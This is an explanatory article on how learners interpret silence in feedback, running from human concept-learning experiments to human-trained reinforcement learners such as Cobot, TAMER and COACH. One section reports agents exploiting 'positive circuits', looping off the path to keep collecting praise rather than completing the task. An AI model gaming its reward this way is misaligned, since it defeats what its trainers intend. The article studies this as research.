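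But the experimenter in this procedure is silent on a fixed schedule, after correct and incorrect choices alike. The likelihood ratio of silence is 1, so it gives people no reason to change their minds, and keeping the same rule is sensible even for someone who doesn't think silence means "right". The law describes behaviour, which looks the same whether people interpret silence as approval or merely see no reason to switch. If an experimenter is silent only after errors, either habit leads the learner to repeat them.

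During blank trials, when people get no feedback, they may forget which rules they have already eliminated. Kenoyer compared several mathematical models of how people eliminate wrong rules and then forget which ones they have eliminated. In the model that best fitted Levine's data, people forgot at a constant rate. In the model that best fitted Kenoyer's own experiment, which had no blank trials, forgetting depended on whether the person had just heard "right" or "wrong". To explain why different models fitted the two experiments, he conjectured that long runs of blank trials give constant forgetting more time to do harm.

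#### Choices that nobody comments on

In the most extreme case, the experimenter gives no feedback. In *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, Lahey and Verplanck gave 48 students who reportedly knew no German a list of German words, each with five possible English translations. None of the translations was correct, and a random key determined which answers counted as "right". All the students went through the list five times, and half heard "right" or "wrong" after each choice while the other half heard nothing.

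The experiment followed up Thorndike's famous 1934 experiment. Thorndike had assumed that without feedback people would repeat a choice only as often as chance predicted, or 20% of the time with five options. His participants repeated choices about that often after hearing "wrong", so he concluded that punishment had no effect. In 1939 Tilton checked the assumption with a group that received no feedback, which repeated choices slightly more often than chance predicted.

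Lahey and Verplanck found a much larger difference. Students who heard nothing repeated their choices 26 to 55 percentage points more often than the other students did after "wrong", depending on the length of the list and the time between rounds. Repetition after "wrong" was again close to 20%. "Wrong" had a large effect that Thorndike had mistaken for none, since it had lowered repetition from a high level to chance.

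More surprisingly, students repeated choices more often after silence than after "right". This supports the broad form of the blank trials law, that people tend to stay with a choice when nobody comments on it, but it also shows that silence and "right" aren't exactly equivalent. Students who received feedback had to remember which answers had been right and replace the others, while those who heard nothing could give the same answers again. The students who heard nothing repeated fewer answers when the rounds were a day apart than when they were back to back, which suggests that many were repeating what they remembered choosing, not what they believed to be correct.

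### Half one way and half the other

If the blank trials law held for everyone, every uninstructed member of a right-only group would take silence to mean "right". Spence proposed this hypothesis in 1970, and Tamase and Hatayama tested it in *The Role of Blank in Verbal Reinforcement Combinations* with an experiment similar to hers. Their results for the other two groups resembled hers, but in the right-only group, nearly half of the participants treated silence as "right" and the rest treated it as "wrong".

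According to Tamase and Hatayama, the difference depended on how people understood the word "right". Those who saw that it came only after correct answers took silence to mean "wrong", while those who thought it came regardless of their answers took silence to mean "right". Both interpretations make some sense. If the experimenter says "right" after every correct answer, silence implies an error. If she says it whenever she feels like it, the learner can infer very little from silence, and staying with the current answer is a reasonable default.

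Noticing that "right" follows correct answers could be a result of learning as well as a cause, because people who have already worked out some of the answers are in a better position to notice it. Spence's experiment with instructions is stronger evidence about cause, because she decided which children knew what silence meant.

A split like this can make a group average misleading. In the four-option example, learners who take silence to mean "wrong" eventually get every question right, while those who take it to mean "right" stay at chance, 25%. A group with half of each would level off at an average of 62.5%, which a reader could mistake for mediocre learning by everyone.

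The choice of word may also matter. English speakers often say "right" to mean "I heard you" or "let's go on", so people may think it has nothing to do with their answers. In one verbal conditioning experiment, a group that heard only "correct" learned significantly faster than one that heard only "right". Both groups heard nothing after errors, so the "correct" group presumably had a better idea of what the silence meant.

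Other experiments found the usual gap in quite different settings. In Tamase's *The Effects of Verbal Reinforcement Combinations Under Double Reinforcements Upon Verbal Conditioning*, 30 undergraduates alternated between doing a task themselves and listening to a recording of someone else doing it. The right-only group again did worse than the other two, despite hearing another person receive the same combination of words and silences.

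In *The function of “Wrong” in verbal reinforcement combinations* (Tamase, 1984), kindergarten children dropped marbles into one of two holes and heard either only "right" or only "wrong". Halfway through, some switched to the other kind of feedback. Children who switched from "right" to "wrong" made a higher proportion of correct choices but responded more slowly. The reverse switch produced no such changes. Tamase concluded that "wrong" provides more information about correctness and makes children pay more attention. But with two holes, both kinds of feedback give the same information to a child who knows what silence means. The children who improved may have been taking silence to mean "right" all along, which became correct only after the switch. The slower responses suggest that attention also played some part.

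### Candy, noise and tokens

Misinterpreted silence is a less complete explanation when the feedback isn't verbal. Penney and Lupton (1961) gave children candy for correct choices, a loud and unpleasant tone for errors, or both. Morrison reports that the candy-only group never rose above chance, while the tone-only group did best. In a close replication in 1970, the tone-only group again did best, but this time the group given both also stayed at chance. Apparently none of the children in either study knew what it meant when nothing happened, so misinterpretation could have caused some or all of the difference.

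In 1967, Spence and Segner told children what all the feedback meant, including the silence, so that they would not misinterpret it. When the feedback was candy and noise, the candy-only group still did worse than the others. After analyzing what the children did from one trial to the next, Spence and Segner rejected misinterpretation as the reason. They thought candy distracted the children from the task more than noise did. Spence later compared fully informed groups that received different rewards, and those with the more distracting rewards did worse.

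In 1969, Whitehurst tried to make gains and losses more alike. Each child started with 30 tokens in a clear dish, which could later buy a small toy. Depending on the group, the experimenter added a token by hand after a correct choice, removed one after an error, or did both. The children knew what every outcome meant, including silence, when no token was added or removed. Those who could both gain and lose tokens did better than those who could only gain or only lose them. Whitehurst concluded that gains and losses were equally effective and that silence had almost no effect. Morrison doubted the conclusion about silence, since earlier experiments had shown informed children using it perfectly well. A child who understands a silent outcome may still react to it less than to a hand taking away a token.

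Fear of the noise might also make children examine the options more carefully. In a 1967 experiment by Penney, children had to tell objects apart by touch, and the noise-only group handled them significantly more than the candy-only group. Within each group, children who handled the objects more needed fewer trials to learn (the correlations were −0.41 for noise only, −0.42 for noise and candy, and −0.61 for candy only).

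Morrison looked for the same effect in vision by recording how long and how often second- and third-grade children looked at two options. His punishment-only group did better than his reward-only group, and the group that received both did not differ significantly from either. But how much the children looked did not correlate significantly with how fast they learned. In all three groups, children looked more after errors than after correct choices. Nothing happened after an error in the reward-only group, so at least some of those children seem to have noticed that a missing reward meant something.

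### When an adult doesn't react

Children outside the laboratory also have to interpret adults who say nothing. Crandall (1963) argued that an adult's lack of reaction could be informative when a child is doing something new and can't yet tell success from failure. In familiar situations the child can judge the result without help, so the adult's reaction adds less. This fits Bayes' theorem, since the same silence changes a belief much more when the child is unsure than when already nearly certain.

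Montanelli and Hill (1969), in *Children's Achievement Expectations and Performance*, modelled their research on that study and a 1964 successor, both of which examined how praise, criticism and no reaction affect children. After criticism, the 10-year-olds in their study tended to perform better at dropping marbles but to expect less of themselves. Children's performance and their beliefs about their ability can therefore move in opposite directions. A child who works harder after an adult's silence may have taken it as disapproval, and measuring only performance would not reveal this.

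### Categories without a simple rule

Most of these tasks had an answer that people could put into words, such as "choose the large one". Ashby and O'Brien (2007) point out in *The effects of positive versus negative feedback on information-integration category learning* that the earlier evidence for faster learning from error feedback came from such tasks. They studied categories without an easily stated rule. For example, a learner might have to combine the length of a line with its tilt, and would get better at sorting the lines without being able to explain how.

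Ashby and O'Brien found no difference between feedback about correct responses alone and feedback about errors alone, and people needed both kinds to learn the categories. But *Comparing the effects of positive and negative feedback in information-integration category learning* (2017) reports three follow-up experiments in which participants completed 2,400 trials and feedback about errors was significantly more effective. The advantage of error feedback therefore doesn't seem to be limited to tasks with a rule that people can state. It is unclear whether misinterpreted silence plays any part in these tasks. Ashby and O'Brien withheld feedback on some eligible trials, so silence could follow either a correct response or an error. Even someone who understood the code would have learned less from silence than Spence's children could.

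## Cobot, TAMER and COACH: learners that treat feedback as a number

A child interprets silence after an answer even without instructions, but a program needs a rule for the steps on which the trainer does nothing. Cobot (2001), TAMER (2008) and COACH (2017) are three well-known learners that store feedback as a number. Designers of such programs can record silence as a zero and let the program learn from it like any other value, leave the step out, or choose an update rule under which a zero changes nothing. The rule matters for all three learners because trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves.

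### Cobot's chat room

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put Cobot into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met and talked. Cobot took actions on its own initiative and adapted to the rewards that many users gave it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes Cobot as passing these rewards straight to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Cobot had no separate model of what people would reward.

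Cobot's designers made it give unusually little weight to future rewards. In most tasks with a programmed reward, the discount factor γ is at least 0.9, so a reward five steps ahead counts for at least 59% as much as an immediate one. Cobot's was 0.7, which reduces that to 17%. Knox and Stone got the 0.7 figure from Isbell. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they found low discount factors in nearly all the earlier work on human rewards, a pattern nobody had remarked on.

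A standard algorithm requires a reward at every step, so unless the designers make an exception, a step on which no user reacts counts as a reward of 0, whether the users disliked the remark, had grown used to it or had logged off. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists Cobot among the projects whose trainers gave less feedback over time, and an earlier version of the paper mentions that this caused difficulties in the chat room. The prediction-error formula from the section on dogs suggests a possible reason. If people stop rewarding a remark they still like, its expected reward falls towards zero, just as it would if they had come to dislike it.

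### TAMER's model of the trainer

Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) around the claim that people consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it. Someone who praises a Tetris move has already considered how it will affect the rest of the game, so the learner doesn't need to add up the rewards that come later.

TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the reward h that the trainer would give for action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0. When the trainer gives a reward, the learner moves its prediction part of the way towards it, as in the prediction-error formula. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as the trainer would. TAMER usually needs no random exploration, because a trainer who keeps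 punishing a bad move will eventually push the predicted reward for that move below that of another.

In 2009 Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris-playing programs with one key for reward and another for punishment. By the third game the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Programs that learned without a person eventually did far better, some clearing hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned almost nothing in the first hundred.

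### Does TAMER count silence as zero?

Other researchers usually describe TAMER as skipping silent steps, which is right for the original algorithm. In *TAMER*, the first paper, Knox and Stone (2008) write that a reward of 0 isn't feedback, since the trainer may have left the learner to carry on with what it has learned. The step remains an unlabeled example, and the model doesn't change. Both algorithms in the 2009 paper also update only if the reward, h, is not 0. The reason given there is that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because she is satisfied.

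Skipping a silent step is right if the trainer wasn't paying attention, but it ignores her approval if she was silent because she was satisfied. Many of the Tetris trainers were satisfied. Most gave no more feedback after the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the learner any better. Because TAMER skipped the silent steps, most learners kept the same policy from the sixth game on.

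In a fast task, even identifying the silent steps takes some work. The other task in the 2009 paper was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, much faster than a person can react. TAMER therefore spreads each key press over recent actions, which in this task means those taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. A step can count as silent only after the corresponding interval following it has passed without a press.

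Later versions built their training examples differently, a change Knox and Stone (2012) report in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. The old method made an example for every recent step each time a reward arrived. The new one makes a single example per step and combines all the rewards that apply to it. In the 2014 article, each example starts with a label of 0, later rewards add their shares, and the example enters the model once it is too old to receive any more.

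An example that has received no reward by then keeps its label of 0, and the designer must decide whether the model should learn from it. TAMER has no single rule for this, and Knox and Stone did both in the same article. They updated the model at every step, with or without a reward, in a task where a simulated robot crosses a grid, but only on rewarded steps in their analysis of Mountain Car. When Loftin and colleagues later compared algorithms, they used M−0 for skipping unrewarded steps and M+0 for learning from them as zeros.

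The zeros in the grid task can't have been rare. Knox and Stone dropped participants who gave feedback fewer than two times per 100 steps but kept anyone who gave it exactly twice, and nearly all of such a person's steps would have entered the model as zeros.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal gave the trainer a way to prevent some of this confusion. They used TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that learned to turn, advance or stay put depending on where the trainer placed an object. The trainer could switch training off with a button on the remote control, and the robot then showed what it had learned without learning anything more. Teaching it to go up to the object took 38.5 minutes, with training on for 27.3 of them. During the other 11 minutes or so, the trainer's silence had no effect on what the robot learned. While training was on, the robot still couldn't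 distinguish silence that meant approval from silence that meant hesitation.

### Praise that pays for going in circles

Knox and Stone's reason for looking only at the next reward depends on what people mean by praise, a question Ho, Littman and colleagues raise in the title of their 2015 paper, *Teaching with rewards and punishments: Reinforcement or communication?* If people use praise as reinforcement, they are giving the learner rewards to maximize, and they should set those rewards so that it gets the most by doing the task. If they use praise to tell the learner that a step was good, they may not think to check what the rewards add up to.

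Loops can distinguish the two. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to follow a path to a door. She praises each step along the path (+1) and stays silent when the dog steps onto the grass (0). The dog can earn +1 each time it steps off the path and back on, and it can repeat this forever, whereas reaching the door ends the exercise. A trainer who thought of praise as a reward for the dog to accumulate would notice the loophole and punish the step onto the grass. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues and Knox's doctoral thesis as evidence that human feedback often creates such loops if a program treats it as a reward to maximise.

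Part of the problem is that the trainer meant her silence about steps on the grass as disapproval, but the program records it as zero. A reward-focused trainer never gives a negative number, so any loop that includes one praised step has a positive total. Knox and Stone describe almost the same strategy, in which a trainer rewards every move towards her and withholds reward for the rest, and say it typically fails with a learner that maximises the sum of future rewards.

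The discount factor γ determines how strongly the learner favors a loop. With γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. A direct route of 19 steps, with praise worth 1 at every step, is worth about 17 because the rewards end at the goal. The learner will therefore circle, even though each step of the direct route brings twice as much reward. With γ = 0, it considers only the next reward, so it prefers the direct route's 1 to the loop's 0.5.

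Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. They took 19 models of human reward that TAMER had learned from Mountain Car trainers and gave each one to a program that maximised long-term reward. All 19 produced the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. As γ rose, the programs collected more predicted human reward and did worse at the task.

Those trainers had taught a short-sighted learner, so they had no reason to avoid loops. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment that varied the learner's discount factor. Forty-two participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid where the shortest route took 19 moves. Significantly more learners reached the water all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or 1. Overall, 86.6% of trainers created at least one positive circuit.

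This mostly supports the view that trainers use feedback to communicate, but their feedback also varied with the learner's discount factor, γ. With γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment. One participant, whose learner had a γ of 0.9, said that only the punishment key worked. People seem to change their feedback when they see that the learner is treating it as a reward to maximise, though in this experiment the change usually came too late or was too small.

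In another experiment, Knox and Stone made long-term rewards work by returning the robot to the start whenever it reached the water, without ending the task. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off future praise, and learners with γ = 0.99 did well. They describe this as the first success with a far-sighted learner trained by a person. An advantage of looking ahead is that the trainer can convey where the goal is, and the learner can find another route if something blocks the usual one.

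### The same step, praised or punished

Cobot and TAMER are both based on the assumption that a given action in a given situation deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start. They expected trainers to raise their standards as a learner improved, so they built TAMER to give recent feedback more weight.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, had to teach it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats), with "Do Nothing" at 0.

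Everyone trained the dog for three rounds. In the last round it always took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. In the first two it had been bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. The researchers compared what people did after the first step of the last round, which was the same for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
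| Bad, so now improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright, so unchanged | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so now getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had performed worse before and to punish it otherwise. The improving group differed significantly from the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This experiment is better evidence than the decline in trainers' feedback over time, because tiredness could explain the decline but wouldn't turn a reward into a punishment.

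MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the learner does on average. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the long-term reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over all the actions it might take there, weighted by how often it takes them. The earlier version of the paper shows why such feedback fades. As the learner comes to choose action a every time, V(s) gets closer to Q(s, a), and the difference shrinks to zero.

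The middle row of the table fits this idea poorly. A dog that always takes the alright route performs at its own average, so the advantage of its first step is 0. A trainer following the formula would have left the slider alone, but people gave clearly negative feedback. They had also seen what a good dog does, so they may have been judging the step partly against the dog's past and partly against the best route.

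### A trainer whose silence changes sides

If feedback roughly follows the advantage, the meaning of silence changes during training. Suppose a task has four actions, with the correct one worth 1 and the others 0, and the trainer reacts only when the advantage is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| How often the learner is right | Advantage of the correct action | Advantage of an incorrect action | The trainer is silent after |
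|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.75 | −0.25 | Incorrect actions |
| 60% | +0.40 | −0.60 | Correct actions |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 | Correct actions |

At first this trainer is reward-focused. She expects mistakes and doesn't comment on them, but she rewards correct actions because they are a pleasant surprise. Once the learner is right most of the time, the trainer becomes punishment-focused, although her way of judging has not changed. The likelihood ratio of her silence rises from below 1 to above 1, so a learner that worked out her habits early and never checked them again would misread her later silences as criticism.

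Real trainers won't have such a sharp threshold, and many may reward correct actions for longer. But the example shows that a trainer's strategy can change.

### How COACH learns, and why zero changes nothing

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the advantage. TAMER derives its behaviour from stored predictions of reward, whereas COACH stores the policy itself as a set of numbers θ. Feedback directly changes these numbers, which determine the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in situation s.

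The update comes from a standard result about policies. Let ρ be the reward the learner can expect from the start of the task. The direction in which to change θ so that ρ increases fastest is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ and d(s) reflects how often the learner is in situation s, with later visits counting for less. In words, the learner should make valuable actions more probable, especially in situations it often meets.

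The learner can't calculate this sum, because it tries only one action on each step. But ∇π(s, a) equals π(s, a) multiplied by ∇log π(s, a), and the factor π(s, a) is how often the learner takes the action. So the inner sum is the average of Q(s, a) ∇log π(s, a) over the actions the learner takes. The learner can adjust θ a little after each action, and the adjustments will point in the right direction on average.

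The learner can also subtract V(s) from Q(s, a) without changing that average. The subtracted part is V(s) multiplied by Σₐ ∇π(s, a). Since the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, their total doesn't change with θ, and this sum is 0. What remains is the advantage. COACH puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

change in θ = α f ∇log π(s, a)

with α as the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more probable and negative feedback makes it less probable. If f is 0, the whole product is 0 and the policy stays as it was.

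If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, this rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But a trainer can't see the learner's probabilities and has to estimate them from the learner's actions.

The real-time version adds a memory of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that feedback can also affect earlier steps. Silence in this version means roughly that the trainer has not yet judged the action. A silent step changes nothing when it happens, but it goes into the trace, and praise a moment later will strengthen the action the learner took at that step.

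### Ten silences after a correct action

To compare the three ways of handling silence, suppose a learner has learned that an action is correct and then repeats it ten times while the trainer says nothing. A learner that predicts rewards starts with a prediction of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, as for the dog whose treats stopped. For COACH, the action starts with a probability of 90%.

| Rule for a silent step | Before | After five silences | After ten silences |
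|---|---|---|---|
| Average in a zero | Prediction 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Skip the step | Prediction 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COACH | Probability 90% | 90% | 90% |

The falling prediction changes the learner's behavior only if it drops below the prediction for another action. If every other action has a prediction of 0, the learner still chooses the correct one. But if another action has a prediction of 0.3, perhaps because the trainer once mildly approved of it, the learner switches to it after the sixth silence. The trainer then has to correct a mistake that arose because she was satisfied and stopped giving feedback.

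Averaging in zeros can be the best choice. Suppose the action was wrong, and the learner had rated it highly only because the trainer pressed the wrong key. If the trainer is reward-focused, the ten silences are a correction, and only the learner that counts them as zeros will act on it. The other two will keep making the mistake until the trainer explicitly punishes it, which a reward-focused trainer seldom does.

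Cobot, TAMER and COACH also don't get the full benefit of a punishment-focused trainer. If the teacher from the opening section, who mostly marked mistakes, stays silent ten times after the same action, the learner should become nearly certain that the action was right. But under these rules, its preference for the action either falls or stays the same.

### Each algorithm with its own kind of trainer

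MacGlashan and colleagues compared the update rules of COACH, Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a simulation with artificial trainers. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action and tries to maximise it. The learner had to cross a grid of eight columns and five rows from one corner to an adjacent one, and the direct route ran through six cells it was supposed to avoid. They ran each combination of learner and trainer 99 times.

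| Feedback from the artificial trainer | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 in a cell to avoid, otherwise 0 | Learns the task | Can fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with a trace |
| The same, with +1 for each move that fits the best policy | Goes in circles to avoid finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| The advantage of each move | Struggles, with 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best |

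Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for, so the last row alone is weak evidence for COACH. Its ability to handle all three kinds of feedback is stronger evidence, although it needed a trace for the delayed rewards in the first row. However, the artificial trainers gave exact advantages, and the slider experiment suggests that people don't.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about silence than it might seem. The simplified TAMER adds each piece of feedback to a running total instead of correcting a prediction, so a zero leaves the total unchanged. A version that averaged in the zeros could have behaved quite differently, particularly in the first row, where nearly every step has a reward of 0.

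### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

Silence is a much larger problem on a real robot. MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, or about 30 times a second. If the trainer presses a button once a second, at least 29 of every 30 steps get no press, and a learner that recorded a zero for each of them would learn mostly from zeros.

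The trainer, who was one of the researchers, gave +1, +4 or −1 with a games controller. The five behaviours involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- *Push–pull*: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- *Hide*: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- *Ball following*: go to the ball.
- *Alternate*: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
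- *Cylinder navigation*: go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time to check the result. The trainer could praise a behaviour less as it improved and concentrate on whatever still needed work. Unlike with Nexi, the trainer didn't need a button to announce when training was over.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the other two, which the trainer taught in parts. For *alternate*, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. By the end of the second lesson, TAMER had partly forgotten the first. For *cylinder navigation*, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave a single +4 meant to strengthen the whole sequence of moves, but TAMER can't apply a reward that far back.

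A separate demonstration showed the forgetting on its own. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first used a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach it to stay still for the ball, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

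An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the burst had raised the prediction for staying to 5, and the prediction for moving forward was 4.5. A single reward of 1 is 4 less than the learner predicted for staying, so with a learning rate of 0.2 that prediction falls to 4.2, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive number makes the action more probable.

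Skipping silent steps would not have prevented this, since the trainer had not been silent. So although skipping and COACH treat silence the same way, they differ when a satisfied trainer gives a little praise instead of none. A trainer whose feedback is fading will give a little praise at some steps and none at others.

The evidence from the robot is still limited. The person training it knew how COACH worked and used methods that suit it, and the paper reports the results without statistics. Knox and colleagues had also relied on their first author to train Nexi, so neither experiment shows how long an ordinary owner would need to train a robot.

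### What a number can say

SABL, the algorithm of Loftin and colleagues, treats feedback as a message that an action was right or wrong. One could argue that learners should do this instead of treating feedback as a number. The best argument for numbers is that people express degrees of approval, which a message with two values discards.

For example, trainers who had seen the virtual dog walk through the green cells tended to reward it for taking a roundabout route, which wasn't correct but was much better. A learner that treats every reward as "correct" would learn the detour as the goal, but if a reward means "better than before", the same route can be rewarded now and punished later without contradiction.

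Trainers also use the size of a number to show what matters most. Knox and Stone told participants in the grid task that pressing the key faster meant stronger feedback. On the TurtleBot, the influence of a +1 or −1 on earlier actions halved for about every half second back in time. The influence of a +4 took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to praise a whole performance at once.

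But when feedback is recorded as zero, the trainer may not have chosen that value. In the slider experiment, people had to respond after every step, so leaving the slider on "Do Nothing" was a decision. On a robot that acts 30 times a second, most zeros only mean that nobody could have pressed a button in time. A learner could keep the degrees of approval and separately infer what the trainer's silences mean, but neither TAMER nor COACH makes that inference.

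The learner's behaviour can also affect how often the trainer stays silent. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, studied how a TAMER learner can draw more and better feedback from its trainer through behaviour that isn't part of the task. Related work by Li and colleagues showed trainers either the learner's confidence in its actions or a summary of its past performance, and Knox and Stone report that this changed both the amount of feedback and the learner's performance. A trainer who can see that the learner is unsure has a reason to give feedback, which should make her silence about the other steps a little easier to interpret.

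By contrast, *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps the learner from receiving rewards it doesn't need. A step can then lack a reward because of the learner's own state, and the trainer may have had no chance to judge it. In that case, the missing reward carries no information about what she thought. If confidence decides which rewards are unnecessary, as the title suggests, treating missing rewards as zeros would be especially harmful, because it would lower the value of the actions the learner was surest about.

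## A virtual dog trained by hundreds of people

Cobot, TAMER and COACH don't try to infer what a trainer's silence means. A learner that did would need to know how people actually train. To find out, Loftin and colleagues had several hundred people train a cartoon dog online and counted how often they stayed silent. Nearly everyone rewarded most of the dog's correct moves. People differed mainly in how they responded to its mistakes.

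### Rats in a corn field

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to teach the dog to chase rats away from a corn field. The dog stands in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat approaches from one of three points along one of the four edges, which makes 12 possible situations. The dog runs up, down, left or right. If it runs towards the rat's edge, the rat flees. Otherwise the rat gets into the field and disappears. The trainer can press one key for reward, another for punishment, or neither.

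This is a contextual bandit, a task in which the learner sees a situation and acts, but its action doesn't affect the next situation. Where the next rat comes from doesn't depend on whether the dog caught the last one, so a trainer can judge each move by itself. The program controlling the dog had no information about which points were on the same edge, so after learning to run up for a rat at the top left, it still had to learn to run up for one at the top centre.

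Two seconds is also long enough for a person to react, unlike the 33 milliseconds between the TurtleBot's movements, so silence here is more likely to be deliberate.

Participants went through a tutorial and then trained several dogs, each from scratch. They were told to stop when the dog had learned the task well enough or seemed unable to learn any more. After each session they described their strategy in their own words.

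### First a judgement, then a choice

Loftin and colleagues model a trainer using three probabilities. After each move, the trainer judges whether it was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she judges the move correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If she judges it incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise gives a punishment.

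A correct move therefore earns a reward only if the trainer judges it correctly and then responds, which has a probability of (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺). Silence can follow either a right or a wrong judgement, so its probability is a sum of two terms:

| Trainer's response | After a correct action | After an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
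| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 is silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.16. If she never misjudged a move, the ratio would be 0.11, so her misjudgements make her silence slightly weaker evidence that a move was wrong.

In the first row of the table, (1 − μ⁺) appears in both columns and cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving (1 − ε) ÷ ε. With ε = 0.05, a reward is 19 times as likely after a correct move as after an incorrect one, whatever the trainer's strategy. The same cancellation happens with punishment. A learner can therefore interpret explicit feedback without knowing anything about the trainer's strategy, but it can't do this with silence. Subtracting the two entries in the last row gives

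probability of silence after a correct action − probability of silence after an incorrect action = (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If the trainer is right more often than wrong, 1 − 2ε is positive, so silence suggests a correct move when μ⁺ is larger than μ⁻ and an incorrect move when it is smaller.

To classify a session, Loftin and colleagues estimated μ⁺ as the share of correct moves that got no feedback and μ⁻ as the share of incorrect moves that got none. A value below one-half means that the trainer usually responded, so a reward-focused session has μ⁺ below one-half and μ⁻ above it. The trainer's misjudgements shift these estimates (to 14% and 86% for the trainer above, instead of 10% and 90%), but this changes the label only when a value is close to one-half.

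The model does not distinguish strong praise from weak praise, and its three probabilities stay the same throughout a session and in all 12 situations. Fixed probabilities are reasonable for a single simple task, but less so for a dog owner who rewards sitting and punishes stealing.

### Who punished mistakes

Two of the studies used volunteers and the others used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are the counts for the volunteers and for the first paid study in which the learner appeared as a dog:

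| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 151 (85%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 25 (14%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The first paper labels the volunteer figures as participants, but they must count sessions, because they add up to 227 and come from only 105 people.

In 96% of the volunteer sessions and 99% of the paid ones, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves. Trainers used a punishment-focused strategy, in which silence means approval, in only seven sessions in the table. A learner that followed the blank trials law and took silence to mean "right" would have misinterpreted most of the volunteers.

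Recruitment explains at least part of the gap between the columns. The volunteers came from a game design class and a computer science mailing list at North Carolina State University, a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement dog training, and a Japanese dog forum. The workers on Mechanical Turk had no particular connection with dogs.

A difference between the two volunteer studies also supports this explanation. In study 1, 64 of 144 trainers' sessions (44%) were reward-focused in their first half, compared with 62 of 83 (75%) in study 2. Dog trainers were far more common in study 2, where only four participants had no experience of training dogs. According to the first paper, study 2 recruited only from dog-training forums, but according to the later journal article, it used the same sources as study 1 in different proportions.

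Pay, as well as recruitment, may be part of the explanation. The paid workers got $0.25, plus another $0.25 if the dog reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to use both keys. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the bonus may have affected people's strategies. In a later study with a $0.75 bonus, 10% of sessions were reward-focused, so at least the size of the bonus doesn't seem to have mattered much.

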